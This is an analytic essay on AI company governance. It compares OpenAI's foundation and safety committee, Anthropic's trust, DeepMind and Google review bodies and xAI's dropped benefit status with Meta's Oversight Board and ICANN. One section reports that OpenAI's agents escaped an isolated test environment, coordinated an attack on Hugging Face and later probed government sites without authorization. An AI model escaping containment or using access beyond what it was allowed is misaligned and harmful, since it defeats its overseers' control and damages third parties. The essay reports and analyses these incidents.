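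When a lawyer asked Taylor in court whether the foundation had its own safety researchers, he seemed to have a different role in mind for it. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". The OpenAI Foundation does fund work on diseases and on making society more resilient to AI, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. But the role Taylor described, which leaves safety to the company, is close to what OpenAI proposed for the foundation in December 2024.

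### Who paused OpenAI's training?

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. The public evidence suggests that management, not the foundation's committee, ordered both pauses.

The August pause followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, roughly 1,200 AI agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The company took a week to realize that its own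 models were behind the attack.

The committee exists to oversee decisions like these. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation but has not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that many training and testing jobs for its Astra models would remain paused until they met stricter security standards. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) attributes the decision to the company. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later.

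In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Earlier that month Altman had talked to employees about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. In each case managers announced or explained the decision, and none mentioned an order from the committee.

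The committee may still have pressed for the pauses in private. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September 11, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), which is based on TechCrunch's reporting.

The committee's power to stop training is also less clear than its power to stop a release. The attorneys general gave it oversight of how OpenAI develops models and the power to require measures that reduce risk. But they explicitly mentioned the power to halt only for releases, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The committee would have a good argument that it can stop a training run, but management could dispute it.

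In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of their most advanced training runs before continuing them. If the committee had to approve those documents, its authority over training would be much clearer. Without that requirement, managers who pause training can also decide when to resume it.

### What the attorneys general can do

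Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. Her office describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state.

The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission;
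- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

Delaware gets notice of the first three. The attorneys general cannot veto a change under these terms, but they would have three weeks to study it and go to court. California can hire experts for this at the foundation's expense. Members of the foundation's board must also be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.

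If OpenAI broke one of California's conditions, Bonta could sue in the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both sides have agreed to settle disputes. The memorandum sets no fines, so he would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Both attorneys general can also use their ordinary powers over charities. For example, they could argue that the foundation's directors breached their duties by keeping company directors who undermined the mission, or by letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

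Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If he learned that OpenAI had misled him, he could in theory challenge the whole deal. But OpenAI has since raised $122 billion from investors, so a court would probably be very reluctant to unwind the deal.

The attorneys general have a narrower role than before the restructuring, because they mainly regulate the nonprofit, which no longer manages the business. In exchange, they have specific promises to enforce, and a missed deadline is much easier to prove than a director's decision to put profit first. One promise is to publish a report, at least once a year, on the company's progress toward its mission. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026, about a month before the restructuring's first anniversary.

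Not For Private Gain checked the conditions one by one that month. It found OpenAI compliant with several, but "potentially noncompliant" with the rule on safety decisions, the duty to give the foundation enough resources and the requirement for an independent majority. The group is a critic of OpenAI and relied on public information. The attorneys general can find out much more, but they meet with OpenAI in private, so outsiders don't know whether those officials share these concerns.

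Jennings has said that her office is "not shy" about going to court, and Bonta has promised to watch OpenAI closely. But California may hesitate to sue OpenAI because it has an economic interest in the company staying. The memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California.

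### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, tried to hold it to its mission. He asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. Bonta's office refused, and OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) notified the federal judge hearing Musk's own lawsuit of the refusal.

Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, continued to contest the restructuring after it happened. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), he accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" with a hasty deal. OpenAI responded in April 2026 by asking both attorneys general to investigate Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accused Musk of repeatedly trying to take over the nonprofit for personal gain, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI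 Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. As a competitor, he was a poor representative of the public, and OpenAI had reason to question his motives. But Kolter's testimony at the trial about the two delayed models is still the best public evidence that the safety committee has any effect.

### The planned listing

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. As of September, OpenAI had not amended its certificate of incorporation since the restructuring. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a listing.

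Fried expects investors to dislike these powers. He told Gioino that if investors will not pay a reasonable price for the shares, OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. OpenAI cannot end California's memorandum alone, because that requires written consent from both sides. But voters elect the attorneys general of both states, and a future one might be more willing to renegotiate.

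Fried and Not For Private Gain raise almost opposite concerns about the foundation. Fried thinks its directors are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023, and that their successors could do great damage to investors. He doesn't expect this soon because he thinks Altman selected the current board. Not For Private Gain warns that the directors may be too loyal to the company to use their powers. OpenAI says its structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

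Nine directors sit on both boards, which makes the fear raised in Not For Private Gain the more pressing one. If those directors put the company first, the foundation's power to appoint them would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, and suggested that one purpose was to fend off a takeover by Musk.

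## What happened to other AI companies' attempts to bind themselves?

Google and its AI unit DeepMind made three attempts to put their work under an independent check, and Elon Musk's xAI made one. Google closed two of the three, and the third is a secret contract that may no longer have any effect. xAI dropped its attempt. None of the four gave a separate body the kind of votes over the company's board that Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation have.

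### DeepMind's contract with Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in 2014. The founders wanted a safeguard before they sold, and Google promised them an ethics board. According to 9to5Google, citing a profile in The Economist's *1843* magazine, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. Under the agreement, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

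On paper, that is more than Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation has today, because DeepMind's board would have controlled the technology itself.

The contract gave outsiders no reason to trust Google, because Google and DeepMind did not publish it or say who sat on the board. *1843* learned of it from a person familiar with the deal. The contract may still have reassured DeepMind's founders, which was probably its main purpose.

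The reported clause would also have been hard to enforce. Once the sale closed, Google owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract, so nobody outside Google could have sued unless the founders kept a personal right to do so. The board's control also began only with AGI, which has no agreed test, so the clause did not cover any systems DeepMind built before then.

DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google for greater independence. They suggested spinning off part of the unit or moving it to a legal structure that nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which relies on a Wall Street Journal story. Instead, an ethics board that was supposed to check Google would review DeepMind's work, though most of its members would be Google executives.

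The managers had little bargaining power when they asked, because the sale had closed seven years earlier. Unlike ICANN's stakeholder groups, they could withhold little except their own work.

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who led DeepMind throughout these events, gave up running it day to day and became Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). If the 2014 agreement still exists, it now covers a unit run by a Google senior vice president who did not found DeepMind.

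### The panel that watched DeepMind Health

DeepMind's health division supplied British hospitals with Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses when a patient's test results suggest a kidney injury. To develop it, DeepMind obtained data on 1.6 million patients from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by handing over patient details to test the app.

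DeepMind had announced a panel of independent reviewers when it launched the division in February 2016. The nine reviewers had unusually good access, which Meta's Oversight Board does not have. DeepMind's reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements and could commission outside experts at the company's expense. The company required only that they publish a report every year. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted by the Science Media Centre, praised the panel's "unfettered access" and separate budget, and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

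For their first report, in 2017, the reviewers used this freedom to pay for a legal opinion on the Royal Free deal and a security audit, which found some minor vulnerabilities. They also asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with the public sector, and it put the next two hospital agreements on its website.

The second report by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) was tougher on the company's business. The panel complained that DeepMind was still not explaining its relationship with Google, a gap it had pointed out a year earlier. The panel also drew up 12 principles, including one against excessive profits from the public sector, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. The report warned that DeepMind could gain too much monopoly power, because its Streams app came bundled with the infrastructure that hospitals would use to access and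 move their data. According to TechCrunch, DeepMind was providing the app essentially free for the first five years.

The panel had almost no legal basis. Reviewers signed a pledge and had to attend at least three of the four meetings a year, but they had no other contract. They worked unpaid at first, as a sign of independence, and then proposed a fee of £6,157 a year. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new members. The reviewers agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

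In June 2018 Dominic King, who ran DeepMind Health, responded to the independent reviewers' second report by writing that their "robust challenges make us better" (King 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). Five months later he and two of DeepMind's founders announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018) that the Streams team would join Google, with King still in charge. The review panel did not move with the team, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it had been designed for a UK entity and was unlikely to be right for a global effort.

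Google plausibly moved the team because it wanted to sell Streams abroad, and there is no public evidence that it did so to get rid of its critics. But that doesn't explain why Google didn't replace the panel. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans to set up a similar panel or to publish its hospital contracts as DeepMind had done. In 2017 the reviewers had found no sign that DeepMind shared patient data with Google, but warned that public suspicion would be hard to overcome. Google was now going to supply the app itself, without a panel to review its work.

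Google moved the business the panel was watching to another part of the company, so it did not have to change the panel's rules or dismiss any of its members. A company can override a guardian body this way whenever the body's authority covers only one unit and the company can reorganize freely.

### Google's external council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, less than five months after the end of the health panel. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four council meetings that year on questions such as facial recognition and to publish a summary.

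The council had no legal force. Google had picked all the members, appointed them for less than a year and promised only that their discussions would "inform" its work.

James's appointment caused an immediate outcry over her views and those of her organization. More than 2,300 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, according to Biometric Update. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned from the council, saying it was not the right forum for him. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google added a note to the top of Walker's post saying it was ending the council.

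Joanna Bryson, another member, regretted the loss. She described the members as people who knew things Google did not and who would probably have criticized it forcefully, whatever the consequences (Bryson, 2019). Even if she was right, Google could have ignored everything they said.

The employees objected to who would advise Google, and Google had no good answer because it had chosen the members alone. If outside groups had each named a member, as ICANN's do for its board, the employees could still have protested, but Google could have told them that it didn't control the seat. Google could also have replaced James and kept the other members, but ending the whole council was easier and caused it only some embarrassment.

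### xAI's benefit status

Musk founded xAI in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. The company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, committed to a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law also required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report on the company's impact.

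xAI's status as a public benefit corporation was a legal commitment, unlike the pledge at DeepMind Health. But a benefit corporation's directors and shareholders can vote to give up the status, and xAI didn't need the consent of a trust or foundation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes state records, found by CNBC, which show that xAI dropped the status in May 2024. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time.

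The yearly report should have made the change easy to notice. Yet a year later, in May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as having public benefit status. Anyone who trusted xAI more for that reason was relying on a commitment that no longer existed. When a company changes its charter without telling the public, outsiders can find out only by checking the state's records, which few people do.

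xAI has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. The merger did not cost the public this protection, because xAI had given it up 21 months earlier. No guardian body with power over xAI inside SpaceX is publicly known.

### What other developers have now

Google now relies on internal bodies. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves new model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of Google's senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. The Alphabet directors on the council could already overrule management, so the council gives them no new power, though it may make them better informed.

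Outsiders test Google's models. Before it released Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. These testers can find a dangerous flaw, but Google still decides whether to release the model.

Google also launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum where the company's researchers and outsiders can work on big questions about AI. A forum like this doesn't bind anyone, though it may produce useful research.

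Jeff Dean, who spent 27 years at Google, is starting Discovery Loop as an independent public benefit corporation, the legal form that xAI gave up. Google is an investor and cloud provider. By itself, that legal status would be no harder for Discovery Loop to drop than it was for xAI.

Meta's Oversight Board has no say over when Meta releases a model. Microsoft's ordinary shareholders elect its whole board, so no separate body elects directors the way Anthropic's trust does.

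### Did stronger legal anchors last longer?

The table sorts the AI companies' devices by what held them in place.

| Device | Held in place by | How long it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council | Publicity | 9 days | Google ended it after protests |
| DeepMind Health's panel | Publicity and a pledge | 2 years and 9 months | Google took over the team without the panel |
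| DeepMind's ethics board | A secret contract | Unknown | By 2021 Google planned to have mostly its own executives review DeepMind |
| xAI's benefit status | Its corporate charter | 14 months at most | xAI dropped it |
| Anthropic's trust | A separate owner of votes | Since 2023 | Still elects directors |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | A separate owner of votes | Since 2019 | Kept control in the 2025 restructuring, with narrower powers |

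The two devices that give votes to a separate owner have survived. The company or its parent could remove or work around the four weaker devices without asking anyone else. Among these four, a stronger legal form did not mean a longer life, since xAI's charter commitment lasted about half as long as the health panel's pledge. A charter clause protects little if the people who made the promise also have the votes to cancel it.

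Even a separate owner may not be enough, since the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit themselves planned to give up its control in 2024.

Six cases is a small sample, and three of them come from Google. Anthropic's trust has lasted less than a year longer than the health panel did, so it is early to count it as a success. The companies that chose stronger devices may have been more willing to be bound, in which case their devices might have lasted longer under any legal form. DeepMind offers a little evidence on this. Its managers wanted a stronger structure and seem to have been sincere, but they could not get one without Alphabet's consent.

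How long a device lasts is also a poor measure of how much good it does. The health panel had almost no legal protection, yet it published two critical reports, and DeepMind made some of the changes the panel asked for. Anthropic's trust is much harder to remove, but it has no comparable public record.

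## How much independence did AI companies copy?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their guardian bodies more say over who becomes a director than the Oversight Board or ICANN's community has. But ICANN's bylaws protect the community's power better than either company protects its guardian body's.

The table compares the four devices on the first five of the eight questions. Power over directors and power over single decisions have separate rows because a guardian can have one without the other. Each mark compares an AI company's device with the earlier device named in brackets. "Copied" means the two are about equally strong, not that anyone borrowed the idea.

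| Question | Oversight Board (Meta) | Empowered Community (ICANN) | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the guardians? | Members pick new members, but trustees appointed by Meta can veto them | Five groups pick their own representatives | Copied (Meta): the company picked the first trustees, who pick their successors | Weakened (Meta): directors pick their successors, and nine also sit on the company's board |
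| Who can remove them? | Trustees can remove members for misconduct; Meta can dismiss trustees at set times | Each group controls its own representative | Stronger (Meta): fellow trustees, at yearly elections | Stronger (Meta): the company's shareholders have no vote |
| Who pays? | Meta, through irrevocable gifts | ICANN, mostly from industry fees | Omitted (Meta): the company supplies resources and has announced no irrevocable fund | Stronger (Meta): the foundation owns more than a fifth of the company |
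| Who can amend or end the device? | Meta, trustees and members must all agree to change the charter | The board proposes and the community must approve | Weakened (ICANN): enough shareholders can act without the trustees | Copied (ICANN): the foundation must approve |
| What power does it have over directors? | None | Can remove 15 of 16 | Copied (ICANN): elects and removes four of seven | Stronger (ICANN): appoints and can remove all of them |
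| Which single decisions does it control? | Whether a post stays up | Budgets, plans and bylaw changes | Omitted (both): none | Stronger (Meta): can block a model before release |

Even so, some borrowing is likely. Meta's trust and Anthropic's trust use the same section of the Delaware Code, and in each, a trust company handles administration while trustees make the decisions. Morley and colleagues also worked on Anthropic's design with Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who had earlier suggested the Oversight Board to Facebook.

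### Where the AI companies went further

Under the published rules, Anthropic's trustees are safer from dismissal by the company than the trustees who manage the Oversight Board's money. According to loops, the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules on selection.

Meta could close this gap at any time. The trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026) lets the company permanently give up, in writing, any of its powers over the trust, including the power to appoint trustees. This would cost Meta no money, but the December 2025 version of the agreement still contains those powers.

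Anthropic also requires more financial independence from its overseers than ICANN does. Its trustees may not own its stock directly, whereas ICANN's community includes registries and registrars whose income depends partly on ICANN's decisions.

The AI guardians also have more freedom to choose directors. Anthropic's trustees can look for candidates themselves, while ICANN's community has to accept other bodies' nominees. According to Delaware News (2025), only OpenAI's foundation can appoint the company's directors, and Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of not objecting to the restructuring.

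Anthropic's trust may even gain influence over time. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough co-founders have left. That slightly overstates its power, since ordinary shareholders would then elect the other three directors. But no single group would hold the majority of general votes that the co-founders have now, so the trust would be the most powerful voter left.

OpenAI's foundation can stop a product before its release, which the bodies overseeing Meta and ICANN cannot do. The Oversight Board usually reviews a post after Meta has removed it or left it up. If an AI model could help someone attack a hospital, a ruling several months after its release would be nearly useless.

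### Ruling on products or choosing directors

The Oversight Board decides questions about Meta's products but elects none of Meta's directors. Anthropic's trust does elect directors, and Popular AI describes how its influence reaches Claude: the trust chooses most of the board, the board supervises the managers, and managers and staff decide how to build, price and moderate the model. The trustees do not decide product questions, so they do not approve Claude's refusals, its content filters or the limits on what outside developers can do with it.

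Suppose Claude started refusing to discuss a lawful protest movement, and the organizers complained. A panel with the Oversight Board's powers could order Anthropic to fix this, and the public would soon know whether it had. Anthropic's trustees could only mention the complaint to the directors they had elected, who could raise it with the managers. The protest might be over before the complaint reached them.

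If Anthropic wanted to abandon its rules on political content, it could do so without consulting a panel that ruled on single cases, just as Meta rewrote its policies in January 2025 without asking the Oversight Board. Anthropic's trust would be in a stronger position, because directors can question a policy before managers adopt it and can replace managers who ignore them. Changing the rules also wouldn't remove the directors' authority over the company.

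A ruling is precise and easy to check, but the company can limit its effect to one case. That may be partly why Meta has obeyed so consistently, since restoring a single post rarely does it much harm. Control over directors can affect every decision in the company, including the expensive ones, but it is a clumsy way to influence any particular decision.

The trustees' power to replace directors is clumsy mainly because using it in a dispute is disruptive. If Anthropic's trustees replaced several directors to stop one model, employees and investors would have to guess what else the new board might do. OpenAI's staff reacted to a sudden dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave. When a seat is already empty, the trustees can exert influence with much less disruption by filling it with someone who shares their concerns. This is another reason leaving a seat vacant for months before the stock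 market listing was a mistake.

ICANN's community can remove directors, and that threat backs up its smaller powers, such as rejecting a budget. Anthropic's trust can make the same threat but lacks the smaller powers. A trustee who objects to one decision therefore has very few options between giving advice and trying to change the board.

OpenAI's foundation has an intermediate power, because its safety committee can delay a single model without removing any directors. Guardians seem more willing to use powers like this than to remove directors. The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two delays, but neither ICANN's community nor Anthropic's trust has publicly removed a director. The comparison is rough, since hearing cases is the Oversight Board's whole job. Still, the power to delay a release is probably the most useful thing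 Anthropic left out.

### Protected money and protected votes

Meta's gifts and the special voting share held by Anthropic's trust can fail in different ways, although both sound permanent. Meta cannot take its money back, and the share has no expiry date.

Meta can't empty the bank account of the Oversight Board's trust by amending its policies, so a large gift protects the board until the money is spent, and then the board needs another. Anthropic's trust holds a voting share, which doesn't run out and elects a majority of directors however much new stock the company sells. However, the share carries only the rights that Anthropic's charter and agreements attach to it, so those rights are only as secure as the rule for amending those documents.

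Meta cannot take back the money it gave to the Oversight Board's trust, but it keeps some control over it. The trust agreement lists fifteen provisions under which the trustees cannot act without Meta's consent. For example, Meta has to approve the plan for investing the money and any transfer to another trust with a similar purpose. If the trustees decided that the board could no longer do its work under Meta, they could not use the remaining funds to start again elsewhere without Meta's approval.

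The amendment rule for Anthropic's share is unclear. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement, the company's certificate and its main contracts with the trust originally all used the same amendment procedures. The certificate should therefore have contained the shareholder override, but loops could not find it in the September 2026 version. Anthropic may have removed it from the certificate, or loops and the company's lawyers may read the text differently.

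The trust has no known endowment, but this matters less than it would for the Oversight Board, which has to pay for staff, research and a stream of cases. Five trustees don't cost much, and they can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense.

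In a serious disagreement, the trustees might doubt Anthropic's own assessment of a dangerous model and want to hire outside experts to check it. They would then have to ask Anthropic to pay for a review of its own work. Anthropic could solve this with a small irrevocable fund, which would need only a fraction of what Meta gave the Oversight Board and would show that the trustees are free to get a second opinion.

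Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission* reports that OpenAI's foundation will initially focus on a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. The foundation could sell ordinary shares to raise the money and still appoint every director, because that right comes from its separate Class N shares. Neither Meta's nor ICANN's guardian has a comparable combination of wealth and voting rights.

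Much of the OpenAI foundation's wealth consists of shares in the company it supervises. OpenAI says the foundation is positioned to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI’s success", so unlike Anthropic's trust, it would lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

### The same people on both sides

If only formal powers counted, OpenAI's foundation would be the strongest guardian of the four, but its membership undoes much of that strength.

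After Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, the foundation had eleven directors, assuming nobody had left, and nine of them were also directors of the company. Only Christiano and Zico Kolter served on the foundation's board alone. If a simple majority decides, those two would need the votes of at least four company directors to do anything, including replacing a company director, while six company directors could act without them. For the separate directors to have a majority, four of the nine would have to give up their seats on the company's board.

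The other devices keep the two sides apart. None of Anthropic's four trustees is also one of its directors, and ICANN's directors have no vote in the Empowered Community. Meta's trust agreement bars the company from appointing a sitting member of the Oversight Board as a trustee, and requires every trustee to confirm each year that no new disqualifying condition has arisen. Meta and the trustees can agree to waive most of these conditions, but someone must first notice the conflict and ask for the waiver.

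The overlap does less to weaken the foundation's power over releases, because Kolter and Christiano both sit on the Safety and Security Committee and can argue for a delay there.

A safeguard meant to earn trust should work even if outsiders know nothing about the directors' characters, but this one depends heavily on the characters of the people who serve on both boards. Those people may still take their duties to the foundation seriously, and some may be the directors an independent foundation would have chosen.

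### Whose consent would end each device?

A guardian's powers are worth little if the bound party can cancel them when they become inconvenient. The formal requirements are as follows:

- **Oversight Board:** The trustees must conclude that the trust can no longer serve its purpose before they can wind it up. Removing the board's powers from its charter takes the consent of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board's members.
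- **ICANN's Empowered Community:** ICANN's board must propose the change and at least three of the five groups must approve it, with no more than one objecting.
- **Anthropic's trust:** The trustees and shareholders can agree to change it, or a large enough majority of shareholders can act without the trustees.
- **OpenAI's foundation:** The foundation's own board must decide to give up its Class N shares, under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).

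Meta cannot legally abolish the Oversight Board by itself, but it can slowly end the Board by no longer funding it.

The board's formal protection also has a gap. Its members have a vote on the charter but not on the trust agreement, which the trustees can amend with Meta's consent. The Oversight Board's bylaws give the trust agreement priority if it conflicts with the charter. In theory, Meta and the trustees it appointed could therefore override part of the charter without a vote by the members. The trustees would first have to decide that the amendment was necessary or advisable for the trust's purpose, which is to support independent review, so they could not honestly use it to silence the board. But the agreement has been through six sets of amendments since 2019, and the latest appears to have given Meta more time to dismiss trustees.

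ICANN's board, by contrast, cannot abolish the community's powers by vote or end them by withholding a donation. The approval rule also works in practice. On May 3, 2026, the board adopted amendments to two articles of the bylaws, and the community discussed them at a forum in June (ICANN, 2026). The *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (ICANN Empowered Community, 2026) is dated July 3. The board had to wait two months for the community's consent, even though the amendments were uncontroversial.

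One way to amend Anthropic's trust arrangement was for the trustees and the company's directors to agree on the change. That option ended when the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. This was a sensible safeguard, because trustees who chose most of the directors could otherwise have controlled both consents.

The shareholder route to ending the trust is now harder to judge, because the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of general votes. The co-founders probably can't end the trust alone, since Anthropic says this takes a supermajority, which normally means more than 50.1%. But nobody else can use a general vote to end it without them. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns public shareholders in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

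Four of the seven co-founders can decide how their share votes. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company that the trust is supposed to hold to its mission. ICANN's board, by contrast, can propose a change to the community's powers but holds none of the votes needed to approve it.

OpenAI's rule looks like ICANN's, because the guardian, the foundation, has to agree to give up its control. Altman, a co-founder, has only one vote on the foundation's board, so he could not release the company alone. But the nine people who sit on both boards could do it together by voting, as foundation directors, to give up the Class N shares. That would immediately free them, as company directors, from the foundation's control. They would first have to give the attorneys general of California and Delaware three weeks' notice, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the foundation's own vote.

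## To whom do these bodies answer, and who can enforce their promises?

Anthropic's trustees are legally accountable mainly to Anthropic and its shareholders, while the directors of OpenAI's foundation are accountable to two attorneys general. Neither company gives a vote or an appeal to the people affected by its models. But a Facebook user can ask the Oversight Board to restore her post, and someone harmed by ICANN's breach of its bylaws can take ICANN to independent review.

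The table covers the last three of the eight questions. Each mark compares an AI company's device with the earlier device named in brackets.

| Question | Oversight Board (Meta) | Empowered Community (ICANN) | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must it publish? | Its rulings, with reasons | Its petitions and their results | Omitted (both): nothing about its own decisions | Weakened (both): a yearly report on the mission, but no reasons for safety decisions |
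| Who can enforce the promise? | Mainly the public, which can see whether Meta obeyed | The community and harmed outsiders, through independent review and then the courts | Weakened (ICANN): the company and some shareholders | Stronger (Meta): the attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| Do outsiders have a vote or an appeal? | Users can appeal | Stakeholder groups vote, and harmed outsiders can appeal | Omitted (both) | Omitted (both) |

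### Publishing reasons

The Oversight Board has to explain each ruling in public, so readers can check whether it treats similar posts alike. ICANN's bylaws require its board to publish its resolutions, its reasons for policy decisions and each director's vote.

Anthropic's trust does not have to make any public filings, according to loops. Its trustees can elect a director, or decide against removing one, without telling anyone why. The stock market listing helps a little, because US securities rules give a listed company four business days to announce that a director has left and require it to describe the dispute if a director resigns over a disagreement. Outsiders would soon learn that the trustees had removed someone, but they would not learn about an argument that the trustees lost quietly.

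As a PBC, Anthropic must also report to its shareholders on its public benefit. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit becomes costly. A company with that leeway could choose a measure that leaves out the cost.

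OpenAI's safety committee does not have to explain its decisions to the public either. Its two requests to delay models became public only because its chair testified in a lawsuit brought by a competitor.

### Suing a public benefit corporation

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. In an unlisted company, those who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

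When investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth $7.6 billion. Since November, any group of investors who together hold $2 million of its stock has been able to sue. OpenAI is still unlisted, so at its March valuation of $852 billion, its investors would need a stake worth about $17 billion.

Shareholders would find it much harder to win a lawsuit than to bring one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that the loose legal test lets directors give profit whatever weight they like. Even OpenAI directors who fail this test would not normally have to pay damages unless they had a personal conflict of interest, so shareholders have little to gain by suing.

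Delaware's Court of Chancery confirmed in July 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation "must balance" shareholders' interests with those of others, according to Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026). That makes the duty legally binding, but it doesn't settle how much profit a company should give up for safety.

PBC status is therefore more useful to directors than to the public. Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter. He thinks its directors had to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was so high, even if they believed he would run the platform badly. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed that concern, but its users could not have forced them to.

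People harmed by a public benefit corporation's products cannot sue it for neglecting its stated purpose, because its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Without this limit, anyone on Earth could challenge any Anthropic release, since the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity.

If an AI company's agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can sue for its losses under ordinary law. OpenAI already faces several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT, as Gioino notes. But the hospital cannot argue in court that the company's directors neglected humanity's interests.

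Its case might still affect the board indirectly. Delaware directors must try to monitor the risks most critical to their business. In slides for a July class, Gadinis (2026) argues that a verdict finding a product's design unreasonably dangerous would make consumer safety one of those risks. Directors who then ignored it could breach their duty of loyalty. This could be a powerful incentive, but someone has to be hurt first, and the claim against the directors would belong to the company and its shareholders.

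### Suing the trustees

Anthropic acknowledged that being a public benefit corporation does not make its directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders, and gave this as a reason for creating the trust. But the trust does not let the public sue either.

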